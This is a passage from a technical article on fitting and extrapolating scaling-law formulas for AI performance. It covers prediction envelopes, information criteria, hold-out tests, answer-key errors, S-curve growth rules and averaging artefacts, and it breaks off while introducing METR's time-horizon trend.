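2. Take the box with the smallest lower bound and cut it in half across its widest side.
3. Calculate a lower bound for each half, and the actual error of the fits at its lowest and highest corners. Keep the best fit found so far.
4. Discard any half whose lower bound is no smaller than the error of the best fit, since it cannot contain a better one.
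5. Repeat from step 2 until the error of the best fit is within ε of the smallest remaining lower bound.

The bounds tighten as the boxes shrink, so the search always ends. It returns a fit and a proof that no fit in the starting box has an error more than ε lower.

A second search finds the envelope. For the upper end, it always examines the box with the highest possible prediction at the target scale first. It discards boxes that cannot contain a near-optimal fit and halves those that might. When every fit in the top box is within the tolerance plus a small margin, the highest prediction in that box is the upper end of the envelope. The search for the lower end works the same way, starting from the lowest predictions.

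### How wide the envelopes are

Mlodozeniec and Frei first tried the method on artificial data. They generated ten losses at scales from 10^17 to 10^21 operations, using a power law that has no floor and whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33, and added random errors of 2%. They then fitted a power law with a floor. Two of the fits had errors within 1% of the minimum, but at 300 times the training range their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. At that scale, the losses predicted by all fits this close to the minimum ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

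This curve was designed so that quite different fits would match it well, so 74.6-fold shows what can happen, not what is typical. The true curve also lies outside the envelope. Its formula gives a loss of about 0.045 at 300 times the training range, far below 0.120. The true curve has a bend that the fitted formula lacks, so the near-optimal fits approximate the bend with a floor the true curve does not have. The envelope includes every good choice of constants for one formula, but it does not allow for the formula being wrong.

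Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four real data sets with 81 to 149 runs each. Two came from the published charts for Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3, and the others were an Apple data set and Delphi, an open collection of models. They fitted the five-constant Chinchilla formula in the standard way, running a local optimizer from 3,125 starting points and keeping the best result. Then, among fits with the same or lower error, they searched for those that gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed for a given loss differed between these two fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

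These envelopes are not directly comparable with the 1% envelope, because the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Part of their width therefore comes from poor optimization. Adding starting points usually helps, but 32 starting points led to a better fit than 3,125 did for Llama 3.

The envelopes for real data are also not certified, unlike the one in the artificial example. Mlodozeniec and Frei found their ends by local search, which may have missed more extreme fits, so the full envelopes are at least as wide as the ones they found. In the worst case, the compute needed for the certified search grows exponentially with the number of constants. The search took less than a minute for each end of the envelope with three constants, but certifying an envelope with five constants and a tight tolerance needed more compute than they had. Their proofs cover only sums of power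 laws with a floor, although they expect the method to extend to other families of formulas.

The method also treats the observed losses as exact. Each one comes from a single training run, and repeating the runs with different random starting weights would change the losses and the set of near-optimal fits. A 1% tolerance is strict given this noise. In an ordinary least-squares fit of three constants to ten points, moving one constant by a standard error and readjusting the other two raises the squared error by about 14%. The Huber error behaves somewhat differently, but if the runs were repeated, a fit outside the 1% envelope could easily turn out to be the best one.

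## Comparing formulas by fit and by prediction

A prediction envelope covers only one formula. To choose between formulas, researchers compare how closely each one matches the points used to fit it or how well it predicts held-out points. The two comparisons can favour different formulas, and a forecast is tested only by predicting performance at scales larger than those used in the fit.

### R² and residuals

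The most common measure of fit is

R² = 1 − RSS/TSS

RSS is the sum of the squared residuals, and TSS is the same sum for a flat line at the average score. An R² of 1 means the curve passes through every point. When scores rise steadily, almost any rising curve has a high R². For the scores 0.30, 0.42 and 0.50, R² is 1 for the power law with a ceiling of 0.66 and 0.987 for the straight line, which has no ceiling.

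Adding a constant to a formula cannot lower R² if the optimizer finds the best fit, so R² favours complicated formulas. Comparing formulas with the same number of constants avoids this problem. Barkeshli and colleagues compared a power law with a floor and an exponential with a floor, each with three constants. The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller for curves of loss against data, and 5 to 100 times smaller for loss against model size, with one exception in the latter group. This is strong evidence against an exponential approach to the floor within the range they tested, but other slowly flattening formulas might fit just as well.

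Patterns in the residuals can reveal a wrong shape even when R² is high. The straight line's residuals in the three-score example are −0.7, +1.3 and −0.7 percentage points, the pattern a flattening curve would leave. All three are smaller than the standard error of a score, so the pattern could be due to chance. Residuals with no pattern show only that the shape is adequate where there are data.

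### AIC, AICc and BIC

Information criteria add a penalty for each constant to a measure of fit. For a least-squares fit to n points, they are

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

Here k is the number of constants in the formula plus one, because the size of the random error is also estimated from the data. The formula with the lowest value is preferred, and only the differences in value between formulas matter.

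The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well a formula would predict fresh measurements at the same scales. AICc corrects it for small samples. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates which formula is most probable given the data, assuming all were equally plausible beforehand. None of them measures accuracy at larger scales.

Suppose a laboratory has scores from ten runs. A log-linear fit leaves an RSS of 12 squared percentage points, and a power law with a ceiling leaves 8.

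| | Log-linear (k = 3) | Power law with a ceiling (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| AICc | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| BIC | 8.7 | 7.0 |

AIC and BIC favour the formula with a ceiling, but AICc favours the one without. The better fit lowers all three criteria by 10·ln(12/8) ≈ 4.1, while the extra constant raises AIC by 2, BIC by 2.3 and AICc by 6. Statisticians usually recommend AICc over AIC for samples this small, so the laboratory has no good evidence of a ceiling. With only three scores, none of the criteria works, because the power law fits them exactly, leaving an error of zero, whose logarithm is undefined.

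Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, used small-sample criteria to compare five formulas for how the influence of earlier words on a language model's predictions fades with distance. The power law came out best for eight of ten collections of text, and the exponential for none. Barenholtz measured distances only up to about 1,000 tokens.

The choice of criterion affects real comparisons too. Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, studied programs that search for valid equations and add them to a collection of rules. A straight line or a plain power law had the lowest AIC in 38% of 213 short runs and the lowest BIC in 50%. The BIC figure is higher because BIC penalizes additional constants more heavily.

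All three criteria assume independent errors, but errors in successive measurements of one training run are rarely independent. A run that is above the curve at step 1,000 is probably still above it at step 1,100. Suppose a more flexible formula improves the fit by 8 AIC points over 100 measurements, but these contain only as much information as 25 independent ones. The improvement is then worth about 2 points, just enough to offset the AIC penalty for one extra constant.

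### Tests between nested formulas

Two formulas are nested if one is a special case of the other. A plain power law, for example, is a power law with a floor of E = 0. The likelihood-ratio test compares them using the statistic

n·ln(RSS of the simpler formula/RSS of the larger one)

If the simpler formula is true and there are many points, adding one unnecessary constant pushes the statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time. In the ten-run example, the statistic is 4.1, which gives a p-value of 0.04. An F-test, which allows for the small sample, gives a p-value of about 0.10.

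The threshold of 3.84 is valid only if the extra constant can vary in both directions, but a loss floor cannot be negative. If the true floor is zero, random error would push the best estimate below zero in about half of all data sets. In those cases the fitted floor is zero, and so is the statistic. The correct 5% threshold is therefore 2.71, and a researcher who uses 3.84 will miss some real floors. For example, a statistic of 3.0 has a p-value of 0.04, but the standard table gives 0.08.

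Tests for a bend in a power law have the opposite problem, because the standard threshold leads researchers to find too many bends. If the steepness never changes, the constants for the position and sharpness of the bend have no effect on the curve, so the optimizer can place a bend wherever the noise resembles one. Simulation can correct both problems. The researcher generates many noisy data sets from the simpler formula, fits both formulas to each one, and counts how often the larger formula improves the fit by at least as much as it did on the real data.

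A researcher can compare a ceiling with a straight line without running into the boundary by writing the power law as score = a + s·(1 − C^(−B))/B. A positive B gives a ceiling, zero gives the straight line, and a negative B gives accelerating gains. The ordinary test works as long as the optimizer can try negative values of B.

### Random and high-end hold-outs

In random cross-validation, the researcher leaves out some of the points at random, fits the formula to the rest, predicts the missing points, and repeats this with other selections. If two of ten runs are left out, the largest run is among them only a fifth of the time, so most predictions interpolate between neighbouring scales. With large samples, leaving out one point at a time tends to favour the same formula as AIC. Averaging over all the omitted points can also hide a failure at the largest scale, such as the large error for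 Shen and colleagues' biggest chess model, the only one that required extrapolating upwards.

In a high-end hold-out, the researcher fits only the smaller scales and predicts the larger ones. This imitates a real forecast, but a single split can be misleading if the held-out runs happened to do unusually well. Repeating the forecast from successive cut-offs is more informative. With twelve runs, each using twice the compute of the one before, the researcher can fit the first six and predict the other six, then fit seven and predict five, and so on. Grouping the errors by how far each predicted run is above the cut-off shows how quickly the forecasts get worse. If the fitted ceiling rises each time the cut-off moves up, the formula is probably flattening too early. But the forecasts share most of their data, so six from one curve provide much less evidence than forecasts for six separate curves.

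A hold-out is a fair test only if the researcher has not used it to choose the formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues suggest choosing the number of bends in a broken power law by holding out the largest of the points meant for fitting, then testing the forecast on a separate group of still larger points. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* extends this to several resources by requiring that no run used for fitting exceed a validation run in every resource at once. After choosing the number of bends, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues add the validation runs back to the fitting data and keep the final test runs separate.

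Each hold-out set removes the largest remaining runs, which contain the most information about the ceiling. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial curves to infer the number of bends directly, so choosing that number requires no validation runs.

### Why the better fit can predict worse

A forecast can be wrong because the formula has the wrong shape or because noise in the data has distorted its constants. Adding a constant can reduce the error from the shape, but it usually increases the error from noise, which grows as the forecast extends further beyond the data.

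We can calculate both errors for the three-score example. Suppose the true scores follow the power law with a ceiling of 0.66, which gives 0.553 at 1,000 units of compute. The straight line predicts 0.607 on average, which is 5.3 points too high. The power law has the right shape, but its forecast is more sensitive to errors in the scores. The table shows the approximate typical error (root mean square) of each forecast.

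| Questions per test | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 250 | 7.1 points | 9.3 points |

With 250 questions, the wrong formula predicts better than the true one. The true formula still fits better every time, because it can pass through any three rising scores if the second gain is smaller than the first.

The same problem affects the choice of constants within one formula. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the error rate of an image classifier trained on up to 500 million images. Five curves with exponents from about 0.24 to 0.40 almost coincided over this range. The curve with exponent 0.24 fitted best, but the curve with exponent 0.40 best predicted the error rates between 1 and 2 billion images. They therefore recommend judging scaling laws by how well they extrapolate, instead of reporting the best-fitting constants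 without testing them this way.

### Collections of rules that keep growing

Rovai's study shows how a better fit can lead to a worse forecast. In the long runs, programs searched for equations about lists for 500 rounds. Rovai compared a plain power law with a stretched exponential, which contains an exponential of a power of time, and a saturating power law:

size = a·t^B/(1 + μ·t^B)

Here t is the number of rounds. The formula is a log-sigmoid that starts from zero and has a ceiling of a/μ. With μ = 0 it becomes a plain power law. The table shows how many of the five runs each formula fit best according to AIC.

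| Rounds used in the fit | Plain power law | Stretched exponential | Saturating power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 200, 300 or 500 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The preferred formula changed back and forth on short stretches of data, but on longer ones it was consistently the saturating power law. But when Rovai fitted the first 100 rounds and predicted the other 400, the plain power law was more accurate in all five runs. Its typical errors were between 11 and 130 rules, compared with 78 to 504 for the saturating formula, in collections that ended with 912 to 1,210 rules.

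In at least three of the five runs, choosing by AIC after 100 rounds would therefore have selected the less accurate of these two forecasts. Rovai attributes the error to the saturating formula levelling off too early when fitted to so little data. According to the constants from the long fits, saturation had lowered the curve by only 2% to 8% after 100 rounds. Even after 500 rounds, the size was at most about 29% of the fitted ceiling. In one run, refitting gave a negative μ, which means accelerating growth and no ceiling.

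Runs of 30 rounds contained even less information. Rovai fitted the saturating formula to them and, after discarding unstable fits, found that the average μ was indistinguishable from zero in each of the three subjects (arithmetic, logic and lists).

Rovai also tested two real libraries of computer-checked mathematics. For the Mathematical Components library, written for the proof checker Coq, the curve shows the cumulative number of recorded changes over 129 months.

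| Formula | R² | AIC | Typical forecast error (changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 0.9953 | 1082.8 | 471 |
| Stretched exponential | 0.9955 | 1078.9 | 1,081 |
| Saturating power law | 0.9953 | 1084.8 | 31,704 |

The stretched exponential had the lowest AIC, but its forecast error was more than twice the plain power law's. The saturating formula matched the plain power law's R² to four decimal places, but its forecast error was 67 times larger. That error was about ten times the total number of changes.

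For mathlib4, a library for Lean, the saturating formula predicted better than the plain power law. Rovai fitted both formulas to the number of new files over the first 30 months and used them to predict the next 30. The typical error was 3,279 files for the saturating formula and 23,896 for the power law. The smaller error was still about a third of the roughly 9,700 files added over the whole period.

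When fitted to all 60 months of mathlib4, the saturating formula had an R² of 0.023, compared with 0.974 for the plain power law. The plain power law is a special case of the saturating formula, so the saturating formula's best fit cannot be worse, and the optimizer must have stopped far from the best constants. The AIC comparison favoured the plain power law by 220 points, but only because of this failed fit. A quick check that the more general of two nested formulas has at least as high an R² catches this kind of mistake.

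### A saturation constant beyond the data

A fitted constant can show that the data do not extend far enough. In *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, Osei (2026) simulated a program that divides a limited budget among people in two groups so that both have the same average predicted benefit. Prediction errors make the true benefits differ, and Osei measured how this gap grows with the size of the error, σ.

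Osei first tested errors from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.2, with 100 simulations of 4,000 people at each value, and compared five formulas. The square-root formula fitted ten times worse than the others. The power law had an exponent of 0.97, almost a straight line. Two saturating formulas fitted better, including

gap = c·(1 − e^(−σ/τ))

where c is the ceiling and τ is the error at which the gap reaches 63% of it. The fitted τ was about 8.3, nearly three times the largest error tested. By this estimate, the data covered only the first 30% of the rise. Osei concluded that they could not distinguish a real ceiling from a slowly bending curve without one.

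Osei then extended the range to 20. A straight line now fitted 30 times worse than the best formula, and τ fell to about 3.95, well inside the tested range. Combining both sets of simulations gave τ = 3.90 ± 0.37 and a ceiling of 0.155 ± 0.010. The last simulations were within 1% of this ceiling.

Random error may not fully explain the drop in τ from 8.3 to 3.95. If the final curve were exact, a power law fitted to its first part would have an exponent of about 0.8, not 0.97. The real curve therefore seems to start straighter than the exponential formula allows, which would make τ too large in a short-range fit.

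This warning sign is easy to check for other formulas. The log-sigmoid that Cheng and colleagues fitted to one of their programming tests had a midpoint hundreds of times beyond the end of the run, so its ceiling told them little about the true one. However, a midpoint that isn't beyond the tested range doesn't guarantee an accurate ceiling. A log-sigmoid fitted to the three scores from a power law had a midpoint below all the runs, yet its ceiling was nine points too low.

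### Large comparisons

Testing formulas on many curves reduces the influence of one lucky forecast. The table shows how often the most successful formula in each of three such comparisons extrapolated best.

| Comparison | Tasks | Most successful formula | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2022 | 72 image | Formula with α | Over 70% |
| Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022 | 72 image | Broken power law | 69% |
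| | 20 language | Broken power law | 75% |
| Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026 | 23 image | Unified scaling law | 61% |
| | 9 language | Unified scaling law | 89% |

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tested 20 language tasks. On language modelling, the power law with a floor was almost as accurate as the formula with α, probably because those curves had already reached the range where they follow a power law. On ten noisier tests of language ability, the formula with α tied with a power law in 1/x + γ, where x is the amount of training data and the constant γ makes the curve level off at large x.

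A formula's share of first places depends on its competitors. When Caballero, Gupta and colleagues added the broken power law to a comparison on the same image tasks, the share of the formula with α fell from over 70% to 14%. Counting first places also leaves out the size of the difference. In one bird-recognition task from the 2026 comparison, the unified law had a typical error of 1.47% and a simplified version had 1.46%. This counted as a loss for the unified law, although the difference was much smaller than the uncertainty.

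In the 2026 comparison, the unified law's rivals included three simplified versions of it that, given enough bends, can approximate any smooth curve as well as the full law can. The unified law's better forecasts must therefore come from the shapes it builds in, such as separate limits for model size and data, rather than from greater flexibility. Neither the Chinchilla formula nor an extension of it for repeated data came first on any task.

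In all three comparisons, the most successful formula was the researchers' own. But *LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023) proposed no new formula. It built a database of learning curves, which plot performance against the amount of training data, for 20 classification algorithms on 246 data sets. The training sets started at 16 examples and grew by a factor of about 1.4 at each step, with 25 different splits of the data at each size.

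Formulas with four constants extrapolated better than the common power laws, exponentials and logarithms with two or three. The Morgan-Mercer-Flodin curve, which is the log-sigmoid with a free starting value, did best overall, and a four-constant Weibull curve did nearly as well. This supports the log-sigmoid for forecasting error rates on small data sets, although Mohr and colleagues advise caution because they had various problems fitting the curves.

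*LCDB 1.1*, the 2025 update by Yan, Mohr and Viering, covers 32 algorithms and 265 data sets, with four times as many training sizes as the first version. They found that the first version was missing curves, which left fewer than 196 usable data sets. The first version also used the complete dataset to fill in missing values, so information from the test examples leaked into training. In the new database, about 15% of the curves get significantly worse at some point or improve faster after a slow stretch. The share ranges from 1.5% for the algorithm CatBoost to 74% for the neural network TabNet. Standard formulas fit these curves significantly worse, since most of the formulas can only describe improvement at a shrinking rate.

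Yan and colleagues also note that extrapolating with a formula often fails to beat the much simpler method of choosing the algorithm with the best score so far. A comparison of formulas should include a baseline like this, because even the best formula may be of no practical use.

The result of any such comparison can depend on details of the fitting, such as which points the researchers discard, where the optimizer starts, and whether errors are measured in raw or logarithmic units. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. Readers therefore often cannot tell whether another reasonable choice would have favoured a different formula.

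### The distance a hold-out covers

In their benchmark, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted each curve up to half of its largest scale and predicted the rest, so their forecasts extended the scale by at most a factor of two. For translation, they tested only one point per curve. Khatri and colleagues also doubled the compute when they checked their forecast. Some forecasts by Caballero, Gupta and colleagues went much further, including one to more than 100,000 times the largest fitted scale. But most of their plots cover the region around a single bend that was already visible in the fitted points.

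A successful hold-out test supports forecasts over a similar distance from a similar part of the curve. Pearl and Reed's curve for the American population was accurate forty years past its data. A forecaster who had held out those years would have had good reason to trust it, but after another twenty years it was 17% too low.

Forecasters can test a formula by extrapolating as far as they plan to forecast. To predict performance at ten times the current compute, they can fit the formula to the runs below a tenth of the current maximum compute and predict the largest runs. If too few runs remain to fit the formula, the data cannot support a test at that distance. Otherwise, they can refit the formula to all the runs after the test. Refitting changes the constants, so they should also check how much it changes the forecast. If several formulas predict equally well, the mechanism behind the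 curve may help forecasters choose between them.

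## Reasons other than fit for choosing a formula

Forecasters who cannot choose between two formulas by fit or prediction often turn to what they know about the measure or the process behind the curve. This knowledge can rule out a formula or make it more plausible, but it rarely determines the ceiling's value.

### Limits on the possible score

A share of correct answers cannot exceed 100%, so a log-linear forecast must fail at some amount of compute. This limit matters more the closer that point is. The best straight line through scores of 30%, 42% and 50% gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute and would reach 100% at about 86,000 times the largest run, so the limit is no reason to reject that line for a forecast at ten times the compute. The line for OpenAI's o1 and o3 would have passed 100% after another sixfold increase, which was a good reason to reject it.

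The 100% limit also doesn't show how high a curve will go before it levels off. A formula with a ceiling of 64% satisfies the limit as well as one with a ceiling of 100%. The assumption that the score eventually approaches 100%, which is built into Tan and colleagues' power law, therefore needs separate evidence.

### Errors in the answer key

Errors in a test's answer key lower not only the test's maximum but also the scores below it. Suppose a share e of the key is wrong, and a model solves a share p of the questions, regardless of which ones have a wrong key. Ignoring the rare cases in which the model and the key make the same mistake, the measured score is

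(1 − e)·p

With e = 6%, a method with a true limit of 75% levels off at 70.5%. If the errors are mostly in the hardest questions, early scores hardly change but later ones flatten too soon. A forecaster could mistake this plateau for the method's limit.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found errors of this kind in their own test, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong, then consulted the physicists who had contributed the problems and learned that the original solutions contained subtle errors. Once the physicists had corrected the solutions, all of these answers proved right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Three uncorrected errors in the key would have limited a perfect system to 94%, because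 each problem is worth two percentage points.

Other parts of the test besides the key also affected the maximum. Two problems left a convention open, so Chandra and colleagues accepted every convention the models used. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one problem with web access because it repeatedly hit its output limit, although it solved the same problem without web access. No model solved the remaining problem, whose solution depends partly on wordplay on the question's terms.

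Rechecking a strong model's answers that were marked wrong can reveal many errors in the answer key, but it misses any mistake that the model shares with the key. It also tends to happen late, because people have little reason to suspect the key while models still fail most questions. Chandra and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that some other physics tests also grade answers inaccurately. Models score lower on some of those tests, even though the problems look easier on average.

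### A growth rule for the log-sigmoid

A theory of how a system improves could justify one formula over others that fit equally well. ByteDance's Seed team used this argument in *EdgeBench*, after fitting five formulas to their agents' average scores over 12, 28 and 72 hours. The table gives each formula's typical error on a scale from 0 to 100.

The last two columns show what the same formulas imply for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Its average score was 39.0 after 2 hours, 45.7 after 4 and 49.8 after 8. Each S-curve can pass exactly through these three scores, and the log-linear form is the straight line that fits them best.

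| Formula | Typical error, all periods | Ceiling for Opus 4.8 | Forecast for 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 | 54.3 | 51.3 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 | 53.0 | 51.2 |
| Gompertz in log time | 0.402 | 55.1 | 51.3 |
| Weibull | 0.404 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| Log-linear | 0.717 | None | 53.4 |

The actual score after 12 hours was 51.3. All four S-curves come within about 0.3 points of it, but their ceilings differ by 3.4 points. Each S-curve has three constants, so a penalty for extra constants would not help choose between them either.

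The similarity between the log-sigmoid and the log-probit is an old problem, which the Seed team trace to the statistician Joseph Berkson. In *Application of the logistic function to bio-assay*, Berkson (1944) fitted the logistic curve to the share of animals killed by different concentrations of a drug. The logistic curve fitted seven previously published examples somewhat better than the cumulative normal curve, on which the probit is based. Stretching the horizontal axis of one curve by a factor of 1.7 makes the two almost the same, with a largest gap of just under one percentage point. According to *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive*, this factor minimizes that gap. The curves differ mainly near the ceiling, which the normal curve approaches faster.

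Since the fits could not decide, the Seed team chose the log-sigmoid for its growth rule:

dy/dτ = β·y·(1 − y)

Here y is the share of the attainable score that the agent already has, τ is the logarithm of the time spent, and β sets the speed. The team explain the product y(1 − y) by treating a task as a network of small parts, in which solving one part makes others easier. In a software task, for example, getting the program to run makes later debugging possible.

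A task might have ten equal parts, each of which, once solved, can help the agent solve the others. When the agent has solved one part, there are 1 × 9 = 9 pairs of one solved and one unsolved part. There are 25 such pairs when it has solved five parts, and 9 when it has solved nine. If the rate of progress is proportional to the number of these pairs, progress is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end.

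The theory also has to explain why the growth rule uses the logarithm of time. The team assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the number of connections the agent has to search, say by ten, while the agent searches at a constant rate. Each step then takes about ten times as long as the one before, so the difficulty reached grows with the logarithm of time. Solving the growth rule gives the log-sigmoid with a starting score of zero.

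### Whether anyone has tested the mechanism

The Seed team first fitted the log-sigmoid because earlier studies had used it to model how test scores change with training compute. They then derived it from the network theory, so the good fit is not an independent test of that theory. The other S-curves also have their own theories.

A log-probit curve would result if the difficulty of the parts were the product of many independent factors. The team reject this because an agent's progress depends on what it has already achieved. They reject the Gompertz curve because its relative growth is fastest at the start, when an agent is still working out how to make progress. This objection is weak because a Gompertz curve in log time also stays close to zero for a long time before rising. They associate the Weibull curve with repeated independent attempts, where nothing learned in one helps the next.

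*EdgeBench* includes two indirect checks. In one, Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks either continuously for 12 hours or in six 2-hour attempts, each starting from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six attempts. This is good evidence that agents build on earlier work, but it does not favour the log-sigmoid over the Gompertz curve.

The other check is a case study of an agent that reconstructed the analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps, and early progress made later repairs possible. These results are consistent with the theory, but they come from a single task. Neither check measured the connections between parts or tested whether progress is proportional to y(1 − y).

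The theory also requires the tasks to be more alike than they seem to be. When their midpoints differ widely, the average no longer follows the growth rule. Suppose an agent has 90% of the attainable score on one task and 10% on another. The product y(1 − y) is 0.09 for each task, but the rule gives 0.25 for the average score of 50%, so the average would grow at about a third of the predicted rate. Published curves for single tasks range from smooth gains to long plateaus with sudden breakthroughs. The Seed team acknowledge that if the midpoints are widely spread, the fitted constants only summarize the mix of tasks over the observed period.

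Even a correct theory of this kind would not determine the ceiling, because the growth rule describes the share of the attainable score and so takes the ceiling as given.

### Averages with a shape that no task has

An average can follow a formula that none of its components follows. Suppose a model makes repeated independent attempts at each problem on a test, and its chance of solving a given problem in one attempt is p. The chance that the first k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems, the average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1).

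| Attempts | Failure rate if p = 50% | Failure rate if p = 5% | Average over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 63% | 10% |
| 99 | Almost 0 | 0.6% | 1% |

For large k, the average failure rate follows a power law, since ten times as many attempts cut it to about a tenth. Easy problems are solved quickly, so the remaining failures come from ever harder problems, on which progress is slower.

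The average success rate after k attempts is k/(k + 1), or 1/(1 + 1/k), which is exactly a log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%, B = 1 and a midpoint at one attempt. Independent attempts can therefore produce a log-sigmoid without any of the connections in the Seed team's theory. The Weibull curve that the team associates with such attempts is correct for one problem, but not for an average over problems with different success rates. The team's experiment with separate attempts is still evidence that agents learn during a run, but the shape of the average curve is not evidence of such learning.

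Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in real data from Pythia language models that made many attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate once success is likely, fell exponentially with the number of attempts. But the negative logarithm of the average success rate across problems fell as a power law.

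They also proved that, for large k, the average follows k^(−b) if the density of problems with a small success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies this distribution of hard problems. The even spread in the table is the case b = 1. With b = 0.5, more of the problems have success rates close to zero, and ten times as many attempts reduce the failures by a factor of only about 3.2.

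The hardest problems also determine the ceiling. If the model has no chance of solving 5% of the problems, the average success rate levels off at 95%. If it instead has a one-in-a-million chance on each of them, the rate eventually approaches 100%. After 10,000 attempts per problem, the two curves are still almost identical, because in the second case the model has only a 1% chance of having solved each of these problems.

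Schaeffer and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution of success rates first and calculating the average curve from it. In simulations with a known exponent b, this method reduced the relative error in b about tenfold compared with fitting the average directly, and it worked well even when they assumed the wrong kind of distribution. But the forecaster still has to assume how many problems have success rates too low to measure, and any estimate of the ceiling depends on that assumption.

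### The law of practice

Psychologists had a similar dispute over how people get faster at a task with practice. The two main formulas for the average response time after N trials were

α + β·N^(−r) and α + β·e^(−rN)

Here α is the floor, β sets the size of the improvement and r is the rate of learning. Each trial achieves a constant share of the remaining improvement under the exponential, but a share that shrinks with practice under the power law.

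In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom averaged the response times of the participants in each of 15 experiments, and a power law fitted better than an exponential in all 15. This pattern became known as the power law of practice and shaped many later theories of learning. But people learn at different rates. The average improves quickly while everyone is improving, then slowly once only the slow learners still are, so an average of exponentials can look like a power law. In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted participants and conditions separately in 17 data sets, and the exponential fitted most of them better.

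*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the same 17 data sets. It added delayed versions of the power law and the exponential, in which learning starts slowly, because a slow start would count unfairly against the ordinary power law, which is steepest at the beginning. An exponential formula was best in 15 data sets, and in 11 of those it was the delayed version. The delayed power law was best in the other two, both on mental arithmetic, and the ordinary power law was best in none.

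The estimated floor depended heavily on the formula. For one participant who practised a sequence of key presses, the exponential gave a typical response time after extensive practice of 1.71 seconds, and the power law gave 0.11 seconds. Evans and colleagues call the second figure implausibly small. In this case, we can use what we know about people's physical limits to help choose between the formulas, although neither estimate comes from observing the participant at the floor.

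Averaging exponential curves does not always make their average look like a power law. In simulated memory experiments from 1997, psychologists averaged 20 exponential forgetting curves whose rates varied at random. The power law fitted the average better than an exponential in only 5% of the experiments. Large, systematic differences between the curves made a false power law more likely. Measurement noise did too, because a memory score cannot fall below zero. With enough noise, the power law fitted better in 97% of the experiments.

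A power law that comes from averaging can still predict the average well, as long as the mix of tasks or people stays the same. It becomes misleading when the forecaster applies it to a single task, treats it as evidence for a mechanism, or changes the test. Removing the hardest problems, for example, would change the late part of the curve much more than the early part. Fitting each task separately and then averaging the forecasts avoids this problem, but single tasks are often too noisy to fit. As a compromise, Evans and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which fits each person's curve while using the other people's data to steady the estimates.

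### Simplicity and past success

A simple formula often forecasts better when the data are few and noisy. In the earlier example with 250 questions per test, a straight line predicted the next score better than the true formula did. This is a good reason to prefer a simple formula for a short forecast, but it is not evidence about the ceiling, because a formula that leaves out the constant for the ceiling already assumes something about it.

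The number of constants in a formula is also an unreliable guide to its simplicity. Evans and colleagues cite a study of forgetting that compared exponential and power-law formulas with the same number of constants. The exponential could fit a wider variety of data when both formulas had an asymptote, but the power law could fit a wider variety when neither had one.

A formula's past success is the strongest evidence when the earlier curves used the same resource and measure, and when researchers followed them far enough to see where they levelled off. The precedent behind *EdgeBench* is weaker because the earlier log-sigmoids described scores as training compute grew, whereas the Seed team measured scores as an already trained model worked for more hours. For the law of practice, the power law succeeded in all 15 experiments, but every fit used averages over participants, so all of them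 could be wrong for the same reason.

A successful forecast is a better precedent for using a formula than a close fit. The Seed team fitted the log-sigmoid to the first 6.5 hours of their 12-hour runs and predicted the rest with a typical error below one point for all five models. But this does little to support the formula's ceiling, because the other S-curves forecast Opus 4.8's 12-hour score almost as well from the scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours.

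## Exponential or S-shaped growth in the length of tasks AI can do

The time horizon has no maximum, so the measure itself does not rule out any formula for METR's chart. Forecasters have fitted an exponential, an S-curve that levels off at a few hours, and curves that grow faster than any exponential. Newer models have passed the S-curve's ceiling, but several other formulas still fit.

### METR's exponential

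METR estimates each model's 50% time horizon from its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. It fits

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t = h, the chance is one half. METR then fits a straight line to ln h against the models' release dates, which gives the exponential trend on its chart.

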